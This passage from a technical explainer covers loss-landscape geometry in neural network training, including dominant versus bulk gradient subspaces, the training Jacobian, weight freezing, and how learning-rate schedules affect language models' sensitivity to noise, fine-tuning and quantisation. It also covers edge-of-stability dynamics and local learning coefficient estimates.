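Song and colleagues also measured how far different optimisers move along each part of the gradient, relative to the size of that part. For the transformer, this ratio is 0.01 in both subspaces under plain full-batch gradient descent. Under Adam with momentum, it averaged 0.0004 in the dominant subspace and 2.66 in the bulk, and training was much faster. This is only a correlation, but *BSFA* (2025) reports a more direct test that scales the two parts separately from step 4,000 onwards. Changing the size of the bulk part markedly affected training speed, while changing the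 dominant part hardly affected it.

### A steep direction that only oscillates

Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss that has one steep direction and one gentle one:

L(x, y) = (1000x² + y²)/2.

With a learning rate of 0.0001, each full-batch step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999. If both weights start at 1, x is practically zero after 100 steps, and nearly all of the remaining gradient is along y. It takes about 6,900 steps for y to halve.

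Adding either 100xy or −100xy to the loss at random on each step imitates small batches. The two terms cancel on average, but each pushes x by 0.01y in one direction or the other. These pushes balance the pull back towards zero when x has a typical size of 0.023y. The slope in x is then about 23y while the slope in y is y, so 99.9% of the gradient's length lies along the steep direction.

The first-order argument fails because it leaves out the effect of the random pushes. By that argument, a step at y = 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.013 through x and by only 0.000025 through y. But the random pushes raise the loss through x by the same 0.013, so moving x gives no net reduction. With dominant-only updates, y stays at 0.5 and the loss averages 0.19 however long training continues. With full updates, y falls to 0.18 after 10,000 steps and the average loss falls to about 0.026. Bulk-only updates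 lower y at the same average rate, but in this example they leave x where it was at the switch.

This account predicts that the alignment will disappear without gradient noise. When Song and colleagues switched the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the gradient left the dominant subspace almost at once, and it returned when they switched from full-batch descent to SGD. The weights followed nearly the same path under both methods. At high learning rates, the alignment also appears without noise, because the weights overshoot the valley floor and bounce between the walls. Updates restricted to the dominant subspace also fail in that case.

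The learning rate determines which part of an update helps. Along a direction with curvature h, at distance c from the valley floor and with gradient noise of variance κ², a step lowers the average loss only if the learning rate is below

2hc² / (h²c² + κ²).

In the example above, this limit is 0.0001 for x, equal to the learning rate in use, and about 0.32 for y. At any learning rate between these limits, a single dominant-only step raises the loss on average and a bulk-only step lowers it. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* that such a range exists for quadratic losses in many dimensions when the two groups of curvatures are far enough apart.

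In the river valleys described earlier, the river can even have no curvature at all. The simplest case in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) is the loss hx²/2 − y, which has zero curvature along y but a constant slope of −1 in that direction. The paper also describes a proof by Wen and colleagues that, for a simple artificial language, easily predicted tokens correspond to flat directions and uncertain ones to steep directions. A language model could therefore still be learning near-certain continuations along directions that someone measuring only curvature would dismiss.

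### How flat is the bulk?

These experiments show that a gradient concentrated in a few directions doesn't imply that learning is confined to a tiny subspace. They are weaker evidence that networks learn in the flattest directions, because the bulk includes every direction outside the top two or ten. In the linear comparison model that Kühn and Rosenow built for CIFAR-10, about 900 directions had substantial curvature. Removing the top ten from such a network would leave about 890 of them in the bulk, along with hundreds of thousands of symmetry directions that can't contribute to learning. Removing the top 100 and then the top 1,000 would show how far down the spectrum the useful directions lie.

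Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, ran a limited version of this test. They removed the 1, 5, 10 or 20 sharpest directions from the updates, beginning at the start of training. In a fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at the lowest learning rate, test accuracy fell slightly as they removed more directions, from 39.6% with one removed to 37.7% with 20. SGD with none removed reached 39.7%.

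They also found that the dominant subspace has some use. When they switched an MNIST network to dominant-only updates at step 30, it kept improving until about step 50. Without the dominant part of the updates, sharpness rose throughout training, and runs with larger learning rates often diverged. Song and colleagues saw the same difference in sharpness. They suspect that bouncing across the valley pushes the weights towards its wider parts, as label noise does in the two-weight model. When Zakarin and Singh mixed the two parts in different proportions, a larger bulk part gave lower training loss, but the best test accuracy came from mixtures that favoured the dominant part.

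At the switch, the convolutional network classified about 53% of its training examples correctly, and the transformer 69%. Both were still learning, so these runs don't test the late phase, though they do show that a direction with low curvature can still matter for learning.

### Differences that survive training

In *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) measured how the final weights depend on the initial weights, rather than curvature. The *training Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives of every final weight with respect to every initial weight. It describes how the final weights would change if one changed an initial weight slightly and repeated the whole training run. Its singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks small differences between starting points.

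In a quadratic valley with curvature h, continuous training for a time t multiplies a difference by e^(−ht). For t = 10, a curvature of 1 leaves 0.005% of the difference and a curvature of 0.0001 leaves 99.9%. If h is zero, the difference does not change and the singular value is 1.

Belrose and Scherlis computed the full matrix for a network with 64 hidden units and 4,810 weights, trained to near-zero loss on small images of handwritten digits. About 3,000 of the singular values, or 62%, were extremely close to 1. Changing the initial weights along one of these directions changed the final weights by the same amount in almost the same direction. This held for changes from 0.001 up to 1,000 units long. Training magnified changes along roughly 500 other directions and shrank them along about 750. In a convolutional network with 61,706 weights, most singular values were again very close to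 1.

They then moved the final weights by one unit along each direction and compared the network's predictions before and after. Moving along the unchanged directions had practically no effect on predictions for test images of digits. For images of random noise, it changed the predictions about as much as moving along the other directions did. It also had a clear effect for digits with inverted colours.

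The 64 weights from a pixel that is blank in every training image would behave this way, like the weight c on the missing input z in the earlier example. Inverting the colours turns the pixel fully on. The unchanged directions seem to come from the inputs, because they overlapped strongly between random seeds and depended little on the labels, and a network trained on random noise had very few of them.

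Most of these directions probably had a weak effect on the network's predictions for ordinary digits, rather than none. In a randomly initialised network, Belrose and Scherlis found only about 600 directions with almost no first-order effect on the predictions for test images. These overlapped strongly with the unchanged directions, but were too few to account for all 3,000 of them.

Weights can move during training even along a direction with a singular value of 1. With the loss hx²/2 − y, for example, y grows steadily and the loss keeps falling, but two runs that start 0.1 apart in y stay 0.1 apart. Belrose and Scherlis therefore measured the movement separately and found that the weights moved little along the unchanged directions.

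When Belrose and Scherlis allowed the weights to move only along the unchanged directions, training failed unless they widened the space to about 4,000 dimensions. This does not necessarily contradict Song and colleagues, although both papers use the term "bulk". Belrose and Scherlis use it for their 3,000 unchanged directions, but a bulk in Song's sense would have 4,800 dimensions for this network. Even if it included all 3,000, the network could learn in the other 1,800. Training did work when restricted to about 300 of the directions it shrinks most.

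### Training with 99% of the weights frozen

Late in training, very few weights may need to keep changing. In *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers normally for a while and then froze everything except the batch normalisation layers. Like the layer normalisation in the regression transformer, these layers have learned scales and biases, with one pair for each channel. ResNet-20 has 1,376 of these scales and biases, about 0.5% of its weights.

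| Freezing begins after | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 160 passes | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 90 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 passes | 54.8% accuracy | About 6.4% accuracy |
| 30 passes | – | Within about 10% of full training |
| 40 passes | Within 2% of full training | – |
| 60 passes | – | Within about 2% of full training |
| 80 passes | Within 1% of full training | – |

Full training reached 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and about 76% on ImageNet. ResNet-20 matched full training when freezing began after the 80th pass. Only 0.18% of ResNet-50's weights were trained after the freeze.

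The late movement of the other weights may help explain why this works. In ResNet-50, the angle between the current and initial weights stopped changing much after about 30 passes through the training data, but the weights kept moving. For most of the later training, the net movement over each pass partly reversed the movement over the previous one. Much of the distance the weights covered was therefore back-and-forth movement, which was unnecessary for training the network.

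Frozen weights still determine the output. In the two-weight model with target 1, suppose we freeze a at 0.5 and train only b, which rises to 2. Raising a by 0.1 afterwards changes the output from x to 1.2x and raises the loss from 0 to 0.04. Freezing a weight tests whether it needs to change further, and it may not need to because its value is already good.

Changing two trainable numbers can also have the same effect as changing hundreds of frozen weights. If a channel passes through a ReLU into a layer of 64 filters, each 3 by 3, raising the channel's scale and bias by 10% has the same effect as raising all 576 of its outgoing weights by 10%. Training the 1,376 numbers therefore changes the network's function along directions that involve a large share of the frozen weights.

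The choice of directions matters more than their number. Song and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 in 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. Those dimensions came from the path the weights had taken in an earlier run. In the quadratic with one steep direction, this method would pick a direction close to y, while choosing by curvature would pick x.

### Curvature, movement and influence

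Small curvature, small movement and lack of influence can each occur without the others, as examples from simple models show.

| Direction | Curvature | Movement in training | Effect of moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| y in the loss hx²/2 − y | Zero | Steady | Changes the loss |
| a, frozen at 0.5 while b learns | 8 | None | Changes the output |
| Along the hyperbola ab = 1, with label noise | Zero | Slow drift | None on any input |
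| c, on an input that is zero throughout training | Zero | None without weight decay | Changes the output only on new inputs |

Curvature, movement and influence require separate experiments. The Hessian gives a direction's curvature, and removing that direction from every update, as Song and colleagues did, shows whether learning depends on it. Movement is the distance between two checkpoints along the direction, and freezing the direction shows whether the network still needs that movement. Testing influence requires changing the finished weights by a stated distance and comparing the outputs on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

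Once the loss has fully settled, only the last of these experiments can identify an irrelevant direction. Updates restricted to the dominant directions would then leave the loss unchanged, as would updates restricted to the bulk, and freezing almost anything would appear to do no harm.

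## Do language models gain or lose slack in long pretraining?

In pretraining, the longest stage of making a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss is usually still falling when pretraining ends, so the weights have not reached a minimum. One can still test how much slack they have by moving them a fixed distance and measuring how much the loss rises. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* and found that longer pretraining left the weights with less slack. Later studies attributed much of the change to the learning rate.

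### More damage from the same noise

Springer and colleagues trained language models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added Gaussian noise to the weights of each finished model. They scaled the noise to the spread of the weights at initialisation, so its size didn't depend on how long the model had trained. They measured the damage as the rise in *perplexity*, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. At any given noise level, the damage grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. They call this *progressive sensitivity*.

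Perplexity probably understates the effect, because longer-trained models start from a lower perplexity, where the same increase in loss adds less. An increase of 0.1 in the loss adds 3.2 to a perplexity of 30 but only 2.1 to a perplexity of 20. So if the damage measured in perplexity still grows with longer training, the damage measured in loss must grow faster.

Longer pretraining therefore improved the model but also made it more sensitive to noise. At first the improvement outweighed the added sensitivity, so extra tokens lowered the model's perplexity after the noise was added. Beyond some number of tokens, more pretraining raised that perplexity, and this happened sooner with larger noise. Springer and colleagues use the term *catastrophic overtraining* for any case where more pretraining leaves a model worse after a later change to its weights.

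Fine-tuning, in which developers train the finished model further on a narrower dataset, is the change that matters most in practice. With a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning again damaged the model's perplexity on web text more after longer pretraining. Choosing the best learning rate for each new task helped only in some cases. Long pretraining still worsened perplexity on the original web text for four of the six tasks, and performance on the new task itself for two.

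The same thing happened in OLMo-1B, an openly released model with about a billion weights. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in its pretraining to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Its scores were roughly level with those of a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens, although the 3-trillion-token checkpoint had been the best of the three before fine-tuning.

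The 7-billion-weight OLMo showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. By then it had seen about 430 tokens per weight, while the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to show one.

### How learning can make weights more fragile

The two-weight model gives one reason to expect progressive sensitivity. Let the target be s and the loss (ab − s)². Before the model learns the pattern, both weights are near zero and the loss is s². Adding independent noise of variance γ² to each weight raises the average loss by only γ⁴. After learning, both weights are √s and the loss is zero, but the same noise adds 2γ²s + γ⁴. If s is less than 2γ², the noisy model had a lower average loss before it learned the pattern.

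Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer linear networks with d inputs and d outputs. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Learning a pattern of strength σ changes the average loss under noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 0.3 then lowers the noise-free loss by 0.09 but raises the damage from noise by 0.15. Longer training keeps adding weaker patterns, and eventually they add more damage from noise than they remove from the noise-free loss.

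Training can make weights more fragile in this way without removing slack directions. When the two-weight model learns its pattern, the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, rises from 0 to 4s. Its rank falls from 2 to 1, because the weights move from a saddle at the origin to a valley with a flat floor. The model becomes more sensitive to noise but also gains a flat direction.

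### The learning-rate reply

Springer and colleagues point out a weakness in their OLMo-1B comparison. The checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had a lower rate as well as more training tokens.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and Apertus, with 8 billion. The developers of both models held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Rofin and colleagues added fixed-size noise to the weights of many checkpoints and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. They call this measure sharpness, but for small noise it is proportional to a sum of curvatures rather than the largest curvature.

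In both models, sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. The damage from fine-tuning SmolLM3 jumped at the same point. By then, SmolLM3 had trained at a constant learning rate on about 10 trillion tokens, or 3,300 per weight, more than OLMo-1B had trained on when its problems began. This is strong evidence that sensitivity need not rise with every extra token.

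It doesn't prove that the learning rate caused the jump, and Rofin and colleagues say they technically can't claim causality. Developers often also change other things in the final stage. In OLMo-2, for example, the last steep fall in the learning rate came with a switch to higher-quality training data.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, tested the explanation with a different disturbance, *quantisation*, which makes a model smaller and faster by rounding its weights to a coarse grid so that each takes fewer bits to store. How well a model tolerates this is a practical measure of its compressibility, and some studies have found that more compressible models have a lower LLC. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues rounded weights to 3 or 4 bits and recorded the relative increase in loss across hundreds of checkpoints, from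 models with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, the error from rounding was roughly constant for trillions of tokens, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. In OLMo-2, it rose gradually while the learning rate fell slowly, then sharply during the final steep decline.

They also ran a controlled experiment, which isn't possible with the public checkpoints. They trained a model with 160 million weights on 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, and branched off shorter runs at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens, lowering the rate to finish each one. All of the runs ended with a similar rounding error. The error rose slightly during the constant-rate phase, so training length had some effect.

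Earlier researchers concluded that quantisation gets harder as models train on more data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced this result with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly over the whole run. When they instead held the rate constant and lowered it over a short period at the end, the quantisation error did not grow with more data at 160 million weights, and it grew more slowly at 70 million.

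| Test | Weights | Tokens per weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues, noise after cosine schedules | 30 million | 130 to 4,300 | Damage grows with tokens |
| Rofin and colleagues, noise during a constant rate | 3 billion | Up to about 3,300 | Roughly flat |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, rounding after short declines | 160 million | 75 to 625 | Similar error at every length |

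Time spent at low learning rates may partly reconcile these results. Springer's small models all finished at a learning rate of zero, so the final rate can't explain the differences between them. But a cosine schedule spends the last fifth of the run below a tenth of its peak rate, which is about 0.8 billion tokens in a run of 4 billion and 26 billion in a run of 128 billion. The longer runs therefore spent far more time at low learning rates, which may have caused part of their extra sensitivity. Repeating the noise test on the same models, with the final decline in learning rate lasting the same number of tokens in every run, would show how large that part is.

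The controlled rounding experiment also leaves a gap in the evidence, because it stopped at 625 tokens per weight, well below the range where OLMo-1B had problems. SmolLM3 was trained on many more tokens per weight, but its developers lowered the learning rate only once, so there is no shorter finished run to compare it with.

### Pretraining without lowering the learning rate

If lowering the learning rate makes models fragile, keeping it high should help. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-Training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* by pretraining models on the same data with seven schedules. Six lowered the rate, and one held it constant after a short warm-up. They then searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model. For each measure, the table gives the constant schedule's result minus that of the best decaying schedule.

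| Model | Pretraining loss | Benchmark score before fine-tuning | Benchmark score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |

The constant schedule looked worse at the end of pretraining but better after fine-tuning. Its lead after fine-tuning was only 0.3 points over three benchmarks, but it also led by 0.8 to 1.4 points in all three experiments that added a training stage before fine-tuning. In the first billion-weight experiment, the decaying schedules gave a Hessian trace two to three times as high as the constant schedule's. Across the seven schedules, a higher trace went with a lower score after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71).

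This is stronger causal evidence than the SmolLM3 checkpoints, because Yano and colleagues chose the schedule and held the data fixed. It shows that the schedule affects curvature but doesn't rule out a separate effect of token count. The evidence linking curvature to fine-tuning is weaker, because it comes from seven models that differ in other ways, including pretraining loss.

Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate also reduces the damage. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion weights, at several learning rates. When compared at equal training loss on the new data, the models trained at lower rates kept more of their general ability.

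Loss can fall without making a model more fragile. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged the weights of successive checkpoints from a constant-rate run, which cancels much of the bouncing between valley walls without lowering the learning rate. The averaged model was worse at full precision than the models whose rate they had lowered, but better than all of them after rounding to 3 bits. Further training can also make a model more robust. SmolLM3's rounding error fell when its developers trained it to handle longer texts, then rose again in the next stage.

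### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

A high learning rate should hold curvature down. In full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η, each step along a direction of curvature h multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηh. If h is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the floor by more than the last.

Full-batch training tends to raise the largest curvature, or sharpness, to this limit, a process called *progressive sharpening*. The sharpness then hovers around 2/η. The loss may rise from one step to the next but keeps falling over longer periods. This regime is called the *edge of stability*, a phrase used in the title of the 2021 paper on cross-entropy curvature.

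The two-weight model shows why training doesn't diverge when the curvature reaches the limit. With the halved loss (ab − 1)²/2 and a learning rate of 0.021, the limit is about 95. At (10, 0.1) the curvature across the valley is 100, so each step multiplies a small error r in the product ab by about −1.1. Each step also shrinks a² − b² by a fraction η²r², as in the label-noise example. The growing oscillation therefore moves the weights towards a wider part of the valley, until the curvature drops below 95 and the oscillation dies out.

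Halving the learning rate η doubles the limit on curvature and lets the curvature rise. The timing of the LLC's fall in the regression transformer fits this pattern. Language models usually train with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, so the limit applies to a rescaled Hessian. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, the limit is about 38/η, compared with 2/η for plain gradient descent.

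### What happens in large-scale pretraining?

Computing Hessian eigenvalues takes a lot of computation for large models, so Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) used a measure that needs less in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. They find the smallest learning rate at which the optimiser's next update would raise the loss, which usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. Dividing 2 by this rate gives the *critical sharpness*. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, the critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector.

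In the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2, critical sharpness dropped early in training, then rose through the rest of its 4 trillion pretraining tokens and a further stage of 50 billion tokens. This is progressive sharpening at a realistic scale, but the learning rate was falling nearly the whole time, so the rise could be due to the falling rate, the additional tokens, or both. In a smaller model, the sharpness of the rescaled Hessian stayed at the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose once the rate fell.

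Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the true loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated training on it at several learning rates. Negative curvature would make the simulation diverge at every rate, so they added a small penalty to cancel it. If the simulation was stable at the run's actual learning rate but diverged at a slightly higher one, they counted the checkpoint as being at the edge.

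Many checkpoints were at the edge of stability, but not all. Training left the edge when the learning rate became small enough, and after a large drop in the rate, it didn't return for the rest of the run. So a lower rate raises the ceiling on curvature, but the curvature doesn't always reach it. Yano and colleagues' results support this. When they lowered the learning rate to zero, where there is no ceiling, the trace rose only two- to threefold. Something else must limit the rise, possibly the number of steps left to train. If so, the learning rate and the number of tokens interact, and neither alone explains the sensitivity.

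The role of batch size is disputed. In the same experiments, training with small batches was mostly not at the edge of stability. But Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, trained a model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens and found it at an edge of stability at every batch size they tried, from 1 to 1,024. The edge came from gradient noise at small and medium batch sizes, and was the ordinary full-batch edge at large ones.

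A single direction shows how noise can set the limit. Suppose the curvature measured on one example has mean h and variance v, so its variance over a batch of B examples is v/B. The average squared distance from the valley floor then stays bounded only if

η < 2h / (h² + v/B).

With h = 1 and v = 99, the limit is 0.02 for a batch of 1, 0.79 for a batch of 64 and 1.82 for a batch of 1,024. Without noise it would be 2. Small-batch training can therefore be close to instability even when the curvature is far below 2/η.

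Meterez and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a difference in method. They varied both the learning rate and the batch size, which lets them distinguish instability caused by noise from instability caused by steep curvature, while Cai and colleagues varied only the learning rate. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because a high enough learning rate should cross the limit at any batch size, yet the simulations in Cai and colleagues' small-batch runs stayed stable at every rate they tried.

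A more likely cause is that the two groups chose their learning rates differently. Cai and colleagues used a scaling rule to set the rate for each batch size, while Meterez and colleagues searched for the best rate at each one. If the rule gave rates below the best ones, the small-batch runs that used it would have been further from the edge. The groups also used different quadratic approximations, so a fair comparison would apply both tests to the same checkpoints.

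### More fragile, with more slack

A model can gain slack while becoming more sensitive to noise. Suppose one model has curvatures of (1, 1, 1, 1) in its four weight directions and another has (10, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Noise with variance σ² in every direction raises the loss on average by σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures, which is 4 for the first model and 10.03 for the second. The second model is therefore more sensitive to noise, even though three of its four directions are nearly flat.

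| Measure | Curvatures (1, 1, 1, 1) | Curvatures (10, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 4 | 10.03 |
| Average damage from noise with σ = 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Directions with curvature above 0.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Distance each weight can move for a loss of 0.005 | 0.1 in all four | 0.03 in one, 1 in three |
| LLC | 2 | 2 |

The noise does two and a half times as much damage to the second model, although three of its four directions are nearly slack. A language model could therefore become more fragile over long pretraining even as fewer of its directions matter at a given tolerance. The exact LLC doesn't distinguish the two models because it ignores how steep each curve is.

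Weights that compute the same function can differ in how much noise damages them. In the two-weight model, small random noise does about 50 times as much damage at (10, 0.1) as at the equivalent point (1, 1). Some of the sensitivity in long-trained models could come from this kind of imbalance between layers, and none of the noise tests rules that out.

The curvatures that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured don't look quite like those in the second model. They tracked the 25 largest Hessian eigenvalues in their 160-million-weight model. While the learning rate was constant, only the largest eigenvalue rose, and only early on. When the learning rate fell, all 25 rose. The sharpening therefore isn't confined to a single direction, but measuring 25 directions out of 160 million doesn't show what happened to the rest.

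Fine-tuning also differs from random noise because its direction depends on the new data, and that direction heavily affects how far a model can move before its loss rises. Kalra and colleagues measured how far OLMo-2 could move in a fine-tuning direction before the loss on its pretraining text began to rise. When the new data was mostly mathematics, the pretraining loss was about ten times as sharp along that direction as the losses on the other tasks they checked. The model could take the largest step without raising any of these losses when about 70% of the mixture was pretraining text. After real fine-tuning on a billion tokens, a mixture with about 60% pretraining text gave the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge.

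### Counting directions in larger models

Finding out whether long pretraining uses up slack requires counting directions, not just adding up curvatures. Researchers have begun to estimate the LLC in models far larger than the regression transformer, including models with up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of language models released with many intermediate checkpoints.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that the usual sampling method, with standard settings in Pythia-1B, moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. An estimate from these samples therefore describes a region where the model behaves differently from the trained model. Keeping the samples close enough to preserve the predictions left the estimate with almost no information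 from the data.

Ji and colleagues instead restricted the samples to a region where the predictions barely changed, and also computed the eigenvalues of the Fisher information. They did this for each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks at all 154 checkpoints. For a quadratic loss, their estimate is again half of MacKay's sum, with α set by the sampler's settings. If α is far above every curvature, the estimate is roughly proportional to the trace. If α is small, each direction with substantial curvature contributes about 1/2, so the estimate acts as a count of those directions.

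The choice of α can change which of two models has the higher LLC estimate. Suppose one model has curvatures (1, 1, 1, 1) and another has (10, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Setting α to 100 gives estimates of 0.020 and 0.046, so the second model looks more complex. Setting α to 0.1 gives 1.82 and 0.63, so the first model looks more complex. Interpreting a rising or falling LLC estimate in a large model therefore requires estimates at several values of α.

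In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues compared these measures with each part's importance, meaning how much the model's predictions changed when they removed that part. The model's task was to choose the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. Changes in a part's Fisher trace between consecutive checkpoints correlated with changes in its importance (median rank correlation 0.51), though much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The count of constrained directions followed changes in importance across the model's parts, but it didn't track the further growth of a part that already belonged to the bracket-matching circuit.

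These results link geometry to what parts of the model do, but they don't show whether the model as a whole gained or lost slack. They cover one part at a time on one narrow task, and the final model still chose the right closing bracket only 59.5% of the time. A part can become more tightly constrained on brackets while other weights lose their influence on ordinary text.

Meterez and colleagues came closer to the measurement needed by resolving the eigenvalues of their 150-million-weight model over six orders of magnitude, at checkpoints throughout training. The spectrum often had a group of large eigenvalues, whose number depended on vocabulary size, followed by a long tail that fell off as a power law with an exponent of about 1. On the usual definition of that exponent, the thousandth eigenvalue in the tail is about ten times the ten-thousandth. There is no gap to mark where slack begins,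 and halving the curvature cut-off roughly doubles the number of directions above it.

With a tail like this, we can't tell how much slack a model lost from the two- to threefold rise in trace that Yano and colleagues found. If every curvature tripled, about three times as many directions would exceed a fixed cut-off, and the model would have lost a lot of slack. If only the largest few hundred curvatures rose, the count would hardly change. We can't tell which happens in long pretraining from the spectrum that Meterez and colleagues measured, because their model had seen only 20 tokens per weight.

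The missing measurement is a count of constrained directions on ordinary pretraining text, at a stated loss tolerance, in models that differ only in how long they trained. One could train a model at a constant learning rate for several thousand tokens per weight, branch off at many points, and lower the learning rate over the same number of tokens in each branch. At the end of each branch, one would measure the spectrum and the damage from adding noise to the weights. If the damage grew with training length but the count fell, long pretraining would be making a few directions steeper while freeing others. If both grew, the model would be losing slack. Also measuring each branch before its learning rate is lowered would show how much of either change came from lowering it.

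## Does more slack mean a simpler solution that generalises better?

More slack can mean that the weights take fewer bits to write down, that the network computes a simpler function, or that the network predicts new data better. Each of these claims can be true without the others, though people often treat them as one.

### How many bits does slack save?

Suppose a model has one weight w, whose best value w* lies between −1 and 1, and the loss exceeds its minimum by (w − w*)². To send someone n examples, we can first send w and then use the model's predictions to compress the examples. A rough value of w takes fewer bits but makes the predictions worse, so each example takes slightly more bits.

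If rounding w raises the loss by at most ε, encoding all n examples takes at most nε more in total. With ε = 1/n and the loss in natural logarithms, this is at most 1.4 bits. Making the tolerance 100 times tighter would add 3.3 bits to the encoding of w and save at most 1.4 bits on the examples. If it were 100 times looser, w would take 3.3 fewer bits, but the examples could take about 140 more. The best tolerance is therefore around 1/n.

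With a million examples, w can be off by 0.001 either way. That leaves 1,000 distinguishable values between −1 and 1, so specifying w takes about 10 bits, or half of log₂ n. If the loss is (w − w*)⁴, w can be off by 0.032, so about 32 values are enough and specifying one takes 5 bits. If the loss doesn't depend on w at all, any value will do and no bits are needed. In each case the number of bits is the LLC times log₂ n.

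Steepness changes the number of bits a direction requires by an amount that doesn't depend on n. With a million examples, a loss of 100(w − w*)² requires 13.3 bits and a loss of 0.01(w − w*)² requires 6.6. The LLC is 1/2 for both. At this n, the gentle quadratic direction requires only slightly more bits than the quartic one, although its LLC is twice as high.

The idea that more slack means a simpler solution that generalises better is much older than the LLC. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces it to Hinton and van Camp in 1993 and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with roughly constant error. Rounding the weights or adding noise to them within such a region barely changes the error, so they can be described in fewer bits, and the hope was that this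 shorter description would reduce overfitting.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to singular models. It proves that some code sends n examples with an excess length of about λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient. A multiplicity m above 1 lowers this by (m − 1) log log n. The code gives short descriptions to functions that many weight settings nearly compute. For the loss (ab)², with both weights between −1 and 1, the excess length at a million examples is about 7 bits, compared with 10 for the loss b², where a has no effect. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can represent the true distribution exactly. It proves that such a code exists but doesn't give a practical way to compress a network.

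### Do measured LLCs predict compression?

For ordinary rounding, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument. It says that a network with d weights needs about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight to keep the rise in loss below ε. They get this by comparing the volume of one grid cell with the volume of low-loss weights, which doesn't guarantee that the cell fits inside the low-loss region. Suppose one weight has a quadratic loss and a second is exactly slack. With ε at one millionth, the formula gives an average of 5 bits per weight. A grid with equal spacing for both weights needs 10 bits for each, because the steep weight sets the spacing. Getting down to 5 requires a grid that spends nothing on the slack weight.

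Urdshals and colleagues tested whether LLC estimates track compressibility in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable. They compressed the model at each checkpoint until its loss rose by 0.5, which multiplies its perplexity by about 1.65. Other limits on the loss increase gave similar curves.

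| Compression method | As the LLC estimate rises | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range chosen to minimise loss | The model needs more levels; linear fits have R² of at least 0.98 | Fits leave out some checkpoints; method failed on the last checkpoint of the 14M and 70M models |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | The model needs more levels | Poorer linear fits |
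| Replacing matrices with low-rank products | The model mostly needs to keep more weights | Levels off late in the 6.9B model |
| Noise proportional to each weight | The model mostly tolerates less noise | – |
| Noise of equal size on every weight | No simple pattern | Weights change size during training |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Not compared | Loss curves too uneven |

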